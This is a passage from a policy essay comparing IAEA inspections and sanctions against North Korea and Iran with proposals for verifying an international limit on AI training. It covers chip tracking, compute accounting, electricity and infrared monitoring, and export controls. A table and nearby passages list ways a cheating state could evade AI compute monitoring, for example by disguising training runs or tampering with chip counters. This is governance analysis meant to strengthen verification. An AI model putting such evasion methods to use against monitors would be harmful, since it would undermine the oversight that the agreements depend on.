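Inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993 and took samples from glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. Chemists can date such residues because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about fourteen years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so any americium in a residue has formed since the separation. After one year there are about 5 atoms of it for every 100 of the remaining plutonium-241, after two years about 10,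 and after three years about 16. As another check, chemists can measure the share of plutonium-240, which rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

The residues pointed to three separations between 1989 and 1991, from fuel that had spent different lengths of time in the reactor. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reports that IAEA officials thought these had yielded 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, roughly one or two bombs' worth by the agency's yardstick of 8 kg.

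Inspectors could use the samples to date the plutonium, but not to work out how much there was. For that they needed the waste, which would have contained by-products from every separation. American satellite images from the autumn of 1992 showed camouflaged waste sites. When North Korea refused visits to two of them, the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which takes inspectors beyond the places a state has declared. It was the agency's first such request since reaffirming its right to make one.

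North Korea refused again, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was acting on American intelligence. It also refused because the waste would have fully exposed its false declaration and because its leader, Kim Il Sung, wanted something in return for compliance. Peh and Park quote a historian's judgement that he meant to sell it "at as high a price as possible", above all for direct talks with Washington. The board found North Korea in breach without ever seeing the waste. The evidence proved that the declaration was false but did not show whether North Korea already had enough plutonium for a bomb.

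### An enrichment plant outside the inspectors' reach

The 1994 deal brought inspectors back to monitor North Korea's frozen plutonium plants, but on narrower terms than before. They could inspect only Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, and one reactor site at Taechon until a large part of two promised power reactors had been built. Those reactors were never finished. Meanwhile, North Korea worked on enriching uranium, and Peh and Park blame the narrower terms for the inspectors' failure to detect this.

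American intelligence services noticed the purchases. In October 2002 US diplomats confronted North Korea about enrichment, but they could not point to a plant, and North Korea denied having a programme. In November 2010 it showed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues. Their hosts said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges. IAEA inspectors had worked at the complex until April 2009, nineteen months earlier. Few outside experts believed North Korea could have installed so many centrifuges in that time without practising somewhere else first, though nobody has publicly shown where.

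### What satellites reveal about Yongbyon

Since 2009 the agency has monitored North Korea mostly by satellite, and one building at Yongbyon shows the limits of this. Construction began in December 2024, and the outer shell was complete by May 2025. In June 2025 Grossi said the building resembled a known enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Between June and October 2025, workers connected it to the power supply and added backup generators and six cooling units, according to Bénin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l’AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d’enrichissement d’uranium à Yongbyon* (2026). The agency could confirm the building's purpose only after North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, visited on 3 June 2026 and state media published photographs of centrifuges inside.

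The IAEA matched those photographs with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reported that it has room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The agency could not tell how many cascades were complete or running. It also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating in January. On 18 November Grossi told the board that North Korea had started another extension in mid-September, this time to the plant Hecker saw, and had finished the exterior by late October (The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026)).

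VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, has used such observations to estimate that all the known plants together could produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is enough for about thirteen bombs by the IAEA's measure. The estimate depends on assumptions about centrifuges that no outsider has tested. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants, but the IAEA's public reports describe only three, two at Yongbyon and one at Kangson. Either he counted differently or satellites have missed a plant.

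### Tips about Iran

Iran's case began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water site at Arak. The IAEA had not detected either site, but it later confirmed both. Iran argued that it had broken no rule at Natanz because it only had to tell the agency about a new plant 180 days before putting uranium in it. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build.

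In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran delayed them and renovated the building before letting them take samples. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran had to admit that it had enriched uranium there. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005.

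The next hidden plant was Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Western intelligence services had been watching the site for some time before Iran told the IAEA, in a letter on 21 September 2009, that it was building a second enrichment plant. Most outside analysts think Iran wrote because it had learned that others knew about the site. Four days after the letter, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery. The site had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Iran said it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007, and the IAEA replied that no state could do that by itself.

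The dispute that led to the latest finding also started with foreign intelligence. In January 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors used it, along with other information, to choose places to visit. From 2019 they found particles of processed uranium at several places Iran had never declared. Iran suggested sabotage as one explanation, but this did not satisfy the IAEA, which spent six years asking for a better one.

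Governments often know more than they will publish, because publishing evidence can expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. Peh and Park point out that the IAEA helps by keeping such information confidential. The agency can also check the information, which matters because tips usually come from the accused country's enemies and may be wrong. In early 2003 the United States claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors in Iraq reported finding no evidence of this, and they were right.

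### The non-compliance finding and the vote of September 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance. The board cited Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material, according to the text of a later IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and much of the suspected work dated from before 2004. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the IAEA stopped its inspections there, as the IAEA (2025) recorded that September.

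The IAEA board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 and reported it to the Security Council fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, which passed by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the vote also covered a June 2026 resolution, which had told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The case therefore involves both an old question about traces and a new one about a missing stockpile. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but the IAEA's own text confirms that it came in June 2025.

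Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis, and since both hold vetoes, the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". In November he added that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The four Western governments replied that Grossi had repeatedly said there was no technical obstacle (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

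| Case | First evidence | Board's finding | Report to Security Council | First UN sanctions that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | 1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 | October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iran's enrichment | August 2002 | September 2005 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| Uranium traces in Iran | 2019 | June 2025 | September 2026 | None by mid-November 2026 |

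The last row leaves out the UN sanctions that returned in September 2025, which did not follow from this referral.

### Whether detection counts as success

Peh and Park would judge the IAEA by whether it exposes violations and documents them well enough for others to act, since the agency has no power to punish. They think critics judge the NPT by the wrong standard, because if success means that no state tries to build a bomb, every cheat the IAEA exposes counts as a failure. By their own standard, they argue, the system worked in North Korea up to 2003. The Security Council's resolution of May 1993 rested on the agency's finding rather than American intelligence, and the talks that followed led to a freeze that slowed the plutonium programme.

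Peh and Park also argue, more generally, that governments are more willing to punish cheating when it is rare, and that states cheat less when they expect punishment. Detection can start this cycle by making punishment easier to justify and cheating riskier. Peh and Park accept that detection works best where an impartial technical body can send its findings to an institution able to use force or sanctions.

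Inspections did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. Peh and Park end their study with its withdrawal from the treaty, because they regard what happened afterwards as a political question. But the IAEA has continued to document North Korea's plants since then, and the plants have continued to grow. Detection has also often come late. A 2026 commentary by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that Syria's secret reactor went undetected until Israel destroyed it in 2007. Peh and Park count Syria among the IAEA's own detections, because samples the agency took later contained uranium particles. The samples did prove what the building had been, but only after the reactor had been destroyed.

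The Stimson Center would make the Additional Protocol a condition of any new deal with Iran, since the protocol lets inspectors look for what a state has not declared. That would have helped at Natanz, but not much in 1993, when the IAEA already knew where to look and North Korea refused to let inspectors in.

Findings changed events when a powerful government was ready to act on them. The 1993 finding on North Korea helped bring about the freeze, and the 2006 report on Iran led to sanctions within a year. When Russia and China objected, as in September 2026, a finding went on the record but led to no action. Iran's enrichment programme took decades, so a response after four years could still restrain it, but an AI training run that lasts weeks would be over long before then.

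### Checking a limit on AI training

An AI inspectorate would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could check the location immediately, if governments allowed it, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none left. Scher, who later worked on MIRI's draft agreement, and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because a secret site may be hard to find and several small sites can train one model together.

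Other methods come from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its building plans. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the same check could reveal hidden rooms in a data centre, and records from companies that supply its other specialised equipment could reveal an undeclared site. New chips could also report their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity, since anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer from elsewhere.

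Finding out what the chips do is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre logs every job and inspectors re-run a sample on machines both sides trust. Both sides then check that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, takes about 278,000 hours on a single H100 at full speed. A site with 10,000 of these chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so the log would have to account for more than 99.6% of them to rule out one such run. At more realistic speeds, the log would still have to account for about 99%.

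Inspectors could avoid some of this accounting by slowing the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry answers to users, but not the constant exchange of updates needed for training across groups. However, a single group of 128 H100s running at full speed would reach MIRI's limit in about three months, so an agreement with a limit that low would need smaller groups.

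*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty proposed methods and rates how close each is to use. The ratings are based on published research, not on trials against a government trying to cheat. The table lists five of the monitoring methods.

| Method | Ansari's rating | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready now | Own the chips, or rent from several companies |
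| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Ready now where operators cooperate | Disguise the work, or split it between companies |
| Identity checks on customers who rent chips | Near term | Rent in several countries |
| Electricity monitoring | Ready now for large sites | Pass training off as climate simulation or similar work |
| Counters built into chips | Needs research | Alter today's counters through the chip's own software |

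The recognition software identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has tested it systematically on workloads designed to fool it. Even if that accuracy carried over to chip-hours, it would fall well short of the 99% required for the accounting. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for electricity monitoring. Built-in counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. The methods most important to a treaty are the furthest from ready. Ansari would accept methods that can be defeated as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also what the IAEA expects of its seals.

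Inspections can also expose sensitive information. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), which studies nuclear, chemical and biological agreements as well as export controls, discusses this trade-off between transparency and security. The IAEA manages it by letting states hide sensitive details during a visit. The problem is harder for AI, because an inspector with access to a company's code might be able to take the product away on a disk.

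People may be the best source of information. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, because these methods have a strong record and can check almost any claim, including claims about chip production. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds lie detectors and the monitoring of hiring and chip rentals. Iran's exiles show what informants can do, but they had left the country. An employee in North Korea who wanted to report a secret project would have no safe way to do it.

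### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Uranium and plutonium leave traces that inspectors can find years later. Inspectors found uranium particles at Kalaye Electric after Iran had rebuilt the rooms, and they dated North Korea's plutonium from residues several years old. Chips emit no radiation, and a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has run weather forecasts. Its memory holds only its latest work. Electricity bills show how much power a site used but not what the power was used for.

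Nuclear inspectors can still learn a great deal if they arrive years late, but AI inspectors have to be watching at the time. If Iran let the IAEA back tomorrow, the agency could weigh the remaining uranium and reconstruct at least part of what has happened since June 2025. After an equally long gap in AI monitoring, inspectors could count a state's chips but would have little way to learn what it had trained on them.

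Nuclear accounting also depends on a kilogram of uranium being in only one place at a time. If 5 kg is missing from a store, somebody has moved it. But copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so an audit of models would miss theft by copying, which is the kind that matters most.

Large AI clusters are easier to detect than centrifuges in one respect, because they use more electricity. Even at 200 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, several times what modern commercial machines use, all the capacity VERTIC attributes to North Korea would draw only about 2 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so a cluster of 10,000 would need about 13. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which is why *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared imaging particularly promising. It also suggests using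 electricity-grid data, which a government could obtain by espionage if the host refused to share it.

### How large a data centre could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that manufacturers have made about 20.2 million AI chips and that researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly that many chips at most.

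A million H100s in one place would be hard to hide because they would draw about 1,300 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site of 100,000 chips difficult to hide too, but does not rule one out with full confidence. It is less sure about a site of 10,000, which would use about as much power as a large factory and could be inside one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that data centres built underwater or run under strict secrecy would be hard to detect with satellites and supplier records, as would training spread over many small sites.

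This might be good enough for an agreement with a high limit, because a country hiding 10,000 chips could not keep up with companies that use hundreds of thousands. MIRI's limit is so much lower that a thousand H100s running at full speed would reach it in twelve days. They would draw little more than a megawatt, and no satellite could tell the building that housed them from an ordinary office block. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that secret AI research looks harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, since it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. Under a low limit, inspectors would have to depend on tracking nearly every chip and on people willing to talk.

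### Inspectors in a country outside the agreement

Detection is harder in a country outside the treaty. In September 2025, North Korea's mission in Vienna repeated its position that the IAEA has "no legal right" to interfere in a nuclear state outside the NPT. A country outside an AI agreement could say the same, and members would have to rely on satellites, sales records and spies.

Countries outside a treaty sometimes admit inspectors when a supplier insists. North Korea accepted IAEA safeguards on two research facilities at Yongbyon in 1977, eight years before it joined the NPT. It joined partly because the Soviet Union had made that a condition for supplying four power reactors. Members of an AI agreement could offer a similar exchange, selling chips to a non-member that let inspectors monitor the chips. MIRI's rule that only members may buy chips would prevent this kind of inspection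 in a country that won't join.

Inspections accepted in exchange for chips would cover only the chips supplied under the deal. The 1977 agreement, similarly, did not cover the plutonium plant that North Korea built later. A country can also demand political concessions in return for inspections. In September 2026 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. By mid-November his deputy foreign minister was demanding a permanent end to the war, and that Iran's other conditions be met, before inspectors could return to the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

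## What sanctions and export controls achieved

When inspectors found breaches, governments usually turned to economic pressure before anything harsher. Sanctions restrict a country's trade and finance to punish it or change its policy. Export controls deny it particular goods, such as the special steel used in centrifuges. Governments have used both to deter states from starting a weapons programme, to slow existing programmes, and to make a state's leaders bargain. A measure can fail at one of these aims and succeed at another, and arguments over whether sanctions "work" often mix them up.

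### Nine resolutions against North Korea

The Arms Control Association counts nine major sanctions resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The Security Council passed each one unanimously after a nuclear test or a long-range rocket launch.

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, Oct 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods |
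| 1874, June 2009 | Second test | Wider arms embargo, power to search cargo, a panel of experts to monitor compliance |
| 2087, Jan 2013 | Satellite launch | More names on the sanctions list, clearer rules for seizing goods |
| 2094, Mar 2013 | Third test | Limits on bank links and bulk cash |
| 2270, Mar 2016 | Fourth test, satellite launch | Compulsory cargo inspections, ban on aviation fuel |
| 2321, Nov 2016 | Fifth test | Annual cap on coal exports |
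| 2371, Aug 2017 | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375, Sept 2017 | Sixth test | Ban on textile exports, cap on refined oil of 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397, Dec 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels, workers abroad sent home within two years |

UN sanctions could not deter North Korea from starting a nuclear program, since it had already tested a bomb when the Security Council adopted the first resolution. For the next ten years the Council concentrated on weapons, nuclear equipment and luxuries for the ruling elite. It capped sales of coal, the country's largest export, only after the fifth test.

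North Korea's nuclear programme grew while sanctions and export controls were in place. In *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), the political scientists Nicholas Miller and Vipin Narang report that the head of the IAEA thought in 2004 that North Korea had enough plutonium for four to six bombs. Its first test, in 2006, yielded less than one kiloton, which suggests that the device partly failed. Its sixth, in 2017, yielded well over 100 kilotons. That year, the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought North Korea might have as many as 60 weapons.

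That was a high estimate for the time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) estimate reached about 60 assembled warheads only in January 2026, with enough material for at least 90 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, SIPRI yearbook, 2026). It had risen by 10 in a year and by 30 since 2023 (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). Grossi gave a looser figure of a few dozen warheads when he visited Seoul in April 2026, but he reported a "very serious increase" in North Korea's capacity to make more (The Straits Times, *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*). So the arsenal has grown fastest since the Council's sanctions reached their strictest.

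Export controls did little better at slowing the work, because North Korea had planned around them. Miller and Narang explain that it chose a reactor type that burns natural uranium and needs no heavy water, to keep imports to a minimum. It copied the reactor design from published British documents and based its plutonium extraction plant on a Belgian one. It did need foreign help with enrichment, which it got from the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment plant. Iraq and Libya relied much more on imports, which made them easier to stop. In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme, though it had been in secret talks since the spring.

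There is better evidence that sanctions gave North Korea a reason to bargain. Chinese customs data show that its exports to China fell from about $2.6 billion in 2016 to about $0.2 billion in 2018, after the bans on coal, seafood and textiles. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close the Yongbyon facilities if the UN Security Council lifted all the sanctions it had adopted since 2016. He did not ask it to lift the earlier ones, which suggests that they had hurt him much less.

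The United States turned the offer down. A panel of former American officials and other specialists concluded in Iran Watch's *The Next North Korea?* (2024) that Kim had asked for far too much but that the Americans should have made a counter-offer.

Sanctions have also given North Korea a reason to stop talking. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons. At about the same time, the United States imposed financial sanctions over North Korea's illicit trade. North Korea stayed away from the talks in protest and carried out its first nuclear test a year later, citing the sanctions among its reasons. It returned to the talks at China's urging, and in February 2007 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel, aid and the lifting of some American sanctions, including the financial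 ones imposed less than two years earlier.

### How North Korea withstood them

The UN secretary-general appointed the Council's panel of eight experts to investigate sanctions violations. Its last full reports described cybertheft as an important source of income that trade bans could not block. The panel was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, and had heard that the money helped pay for weapons, according to The Korea Times (2024). The United States had claimed that the export bans of August 2017 would cost North Korea more than $1 billion a year, so theft on this scale, a little over $400 million a year, would have made up a good part of the loss.

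The thefts have since become larger. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, Bybit, and the FBI attributed the attack to North Korea. Cryptocurrency did not exist when the UN Security Council adopted its first sanctions in 2006. The Council was trying to block North Korea's use of banks and ports, and stealing cryptocurrency gave the country a way to get money without them.

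For most of the period, China mattered more than the hackers. It accounts for over nine tenths of North Korea's recorded trade. Miller and Narang note that China voted for sanctions while sharply increasing that trade between 2006 and 2014. Trade collapsed in 2018, when China enforced the bans for a time. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American resolution that would have punished North Korea for a series of intercontinental missile launches, and the UN Security Council has not tightened the sanctions since December 2017.

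In March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly extension of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. Western governments accused Moscow of protecting its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine, purchases that broke the sanctions (Associated Press, 2024). Russia's deputy ambassador called the accusations "unfounded insinuations" (PBS's *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea*). *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the vote as arguably the third step in a systematic Russian effort to undermine sanctions it had once supported.

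The sanctions still legally bind every country, including Russia, but the UN has lost its own means of documenting violations. The United States began looking for a substitute within weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, and in October 2024 eleven governments set up their own monitoring team. The team can publish findings, but it has no Security Council mandate, and Russia and China are not obliged to answer its questions. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated from satellite images that Russia shipped more than a million barrels of oil to North Korea between March and November 2024. The legal limit for refined oil is 500,000 barrels a year.

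### Oil and enrichment in Iran

Iran had more to lose from sanctions than North Korea. According to Iran Watch's panel, Iran relied on oil exports and wanted access to Western trade and finance, and its leaders thought the government's survival depended partly on living standards. North Korea's leaders had modest economic needs and gave their people's welfare a lower priority. The panel concluded that Iran was for years determined not to become another North Korea economically.

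Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted four sets of sanctions on Iran, with Russia and China voting for each. These concentrated on the nuclear and missile programmes, but Iran still went from about 3,000 installed centrifuges at the end of 2007 to about 19,000 in 2013. Export controls had some effect on their quality. Outside analysts thought that shortages of high-strength steel and carbon fibre helped keep Iran dependent on an inefficient model, which Khan's network had copied from a Dutch design of the 1970s.

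The measures that hurt Iran's wider economy came in 2012. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled oil payments unless their governments kept reducing purchases. The table's export figures are rounded estimates from the US Energy Information Administration and companies that track tankers. The World Bank has revised its figures for Iran's economy several times, so the table gives ranges where the versions differ.

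| Year | Oil exports, million barrels a day | Economy | Highest enrichment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 2.5 | Growing slowly | 20% |
| 2013 | A little over 1 | Had shrunk by 4–7% in 2012 | 20% (stopped in January 2014) |
| 2017 | About 2.5 | Growing, after sanctions relief | 3.67% |
| 2020 | Well under 1 | Had shrunk by 5–12% over 2018 and 2019 | 4.5% |
| 2024 | About 1.5, mostly to China | Growing by about 3% | 60% |

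Sanctions gave Iran a reason to settle in 2013, but a change in the American position also made a settlement possible. Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president that June after he promised to get the sanctions lifted, and in November his government agreed to stop enriching uranium to 20%. This sequence is the best evidence that sanctions can force a state to bargain. However, American officials had begun secret talks with Iran in Oman before the election, and by then they were willing to consider letting Iran keep some enrichment, which it had demanded for a decade.

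Lost income alone does not seem to explain Iran's earlier concessions, because it did not produce new ones after 2018. That year, Donald Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, and Iran's oil exports fell at least as far as they had before 2013. Iran responded by enriching uranium to higher levels, first slightly above the agreed limit in 2019 and then to 60% in 2021. Iran Watch's panel thinks the Trump administration wanted too much for what it was prepared to offer, since it sought a deal that went well beyond the nuclear programme. Iran had also kept to the previous agreement and lost the benefits anyway, so it had less reason to expect a new one to last.

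Chinese buyers then helped Iran's oil exports recover. By 2024 exports were back to more than half their earlier level, and about nine tenths of the oil went to China, usually at a discount. Iran Watch's panel had noticed that Iran meanwhile seemed less interested in joining the Western economy and more comfortable in an "Axis of the Sanctioned" with Russia and North Korea. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, adding legal bans that Russia and China refused to recognise.

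Unlike sanctions, the 2026 blockade stops tankers at sea, so it does not depend on what risks a Chinese refinery or an Indian bank will take. Because the blockade is part of a war, its influence on Iran's negotiators is almost impossible to separate from that of the bombing. The table compares pressure with enrichment levels for earlier years, but that can't be done for the blockade because inspectors have not been inside Iran's enrichment plants since June 2025.

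### The programmes that never began

North Korea and Iran are unrepresentative cases for judging sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the successes are mostly invisible because they happen before sanctions are imposed. If a country depends heavily on the United States for trade or protection, and the threat of sanctions is credible, a rational leader decides against starting a weapons programme. A leader whose country has few American ties goes ahead. The countries that end up under sanctions are therefore the ones least likely to be swayed by them, and judging the policy only by those countries understates its effect.

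Miller dates the credible threat of sanctions to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring penalties and the United States began to apply them regularly. He finds that sanctions since then have not halted existing weapons programmes but have helped reduce the number of new ones. Only insulated, inward-looking governments have started one. His evidence is a statistical study of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions cases, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Both governments relied on American protection and backed down under American pressure in the 1970s. Iran also fits the pattern, since it lost its American ties in the 1979 revolution, eight years before it bought centrifuge designs.

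Miller's measure of vulnerability is hard to interpret because it combines economic dependence with dependence on American protection. A country that the United States defends has less need for its own bomb, and South Korea may have feared losing American troops more than losing trade. Statistics on which countries started nuclear programmes cannot easily separate these motives. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald still found his emphasis on American sanctions convincing and well supported.

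The theory also applies to civilian nuclear power. Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that states with nuclear power programmes are no more likely to seek weapons than states without them. Such programmes attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Selling reactors abroad may therefore give the seller leverage over the buyer if the buyer cannot easily get fuel and parts elsewhere.

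The threat of sanctions deters a government only if it also believes that restraint will spare it from them. Miller discusses this problem in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, remained under sanctions and was invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader. North Korea received promised benefits late, and Iran lost its sanctions relief while it was complying with its nuclear deal. Miller recommends quicker and more valuable relief, closer consultation with Congress so that the next administration is less likely to undo a deal, and putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes. The bombing of Iran in 2025 made American promises even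 harder to believe.

### What a patron adds

A state that does not depend on the United States usually depends on another country. Miller and Narang find it hard to imagine North Korea getting the bomb without protection from the Soviet Union and then China. They call a weapons programme protected by a major power "sheltered pursuit". China did not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons, but it feared a collapse on its border more. It signalled in 1993 and 1994 that it would not support sanctions, and in 2006 it joined Russia in weakening the provisions for inspecting cargo.

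A patron can defeat sanctions by vetoing them or watering them down, buying what other countries refuse to buy, or stopping the UN from collecting evidence. It can also bring the holdout into negotiations, as China did in 2006, so a patron is sometimes the only government with real influence over a holdout. Other governments find it hard to direct that influence. Washington could not make China press North Korea hard enough to risk the collapse of its government.

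38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues instead that the decisive factor was the neighbouring state's willingness to accept the losses a war would bring. South Korea's president pleaded with the Americans not to strike North Korea in 1994, whereas Israel attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran. This may well explain why there were no air strikes on North Korea, but it does not explain why the Security Council took until 2006 to adopt sanctions, a delay that was due to China's opposition.

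Iran's leaders had few other countries to turn to when their patrons, Russia and China, voted for UN sanctions and China reduced its oil purchases in 2012. But after 2018 China became the main buyer of Iranian oil, and by 2025 both patrons were rejecting UN penalties they had once voted for.

### AI chips as a point of control

North Korea built its reactor from published plans using 1950s technology. No country could build a modern AI chip that way. Chip production depends not only on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML but also on makers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. MIRI's governance team writes in a post that TSMC makes almost all of the processors in only a couple of plants. The team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies worked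 together, no other country would have a realistic chance of making the most advanced AI chips. In this respect, AI chips are easier to control than nuclear technology.

The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, but to keep China behind rather than to enforce an agreement. It banned sales of the most powerful ones to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H800, that met the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about two thousand of them to train the model on which it built R1. The United States banned H800 sales to China in October 2023 and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines.

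Policy since then has gone back and forth. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for China, and by August it was allowing sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government, and the Commerce Department issued rules for these sales in January 2026. The latest change was the tightening of 16 November 2026. Such frequent changes give China good reason to build its own chip industry, which it is doing. In June 2025, though, an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

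Some restricted chips reach China anyway. The most careful public estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. They put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports, court cases and traders' claims. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a single case involving chips worth at least $160 million.

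A leak of 140,000 chips is a minor problem if the aim is to slow a rival that needs millions. But it would be too large for an agreement with MIRI's limit on training, because even 10,000 chips in one place could pass that limit in a few days. Enforcement would have to be much tighter than the United States has managed so far. Chips would at least be easier to track than oil or coal, since only a few factories make them and each chip could carry an ID that inspectors record.

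### What non-members of an AI agreement would face

Scher and colleagues propose that members encourage outsiders to join by offering access to AI infrastructure, and press those who refuse with sanctions and visa bans. In MIRI's more detailed post, members would refuse to sell non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them, limit their access to raw materials for chipmaking, and ban imports of AI services developed in those countries. They would also make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help prohibited research anywhere. Countries that joined could use members' computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help and have part of their costs paid.

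Import bans are meant to protect companies inside the agreement from competitors outside it, which could skip the costs of monitoring and undercut them. Companies that were undercut would lobby their governments to leave or never to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bars its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, and in 1997 American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify it partly because they did not want to lose that trade.

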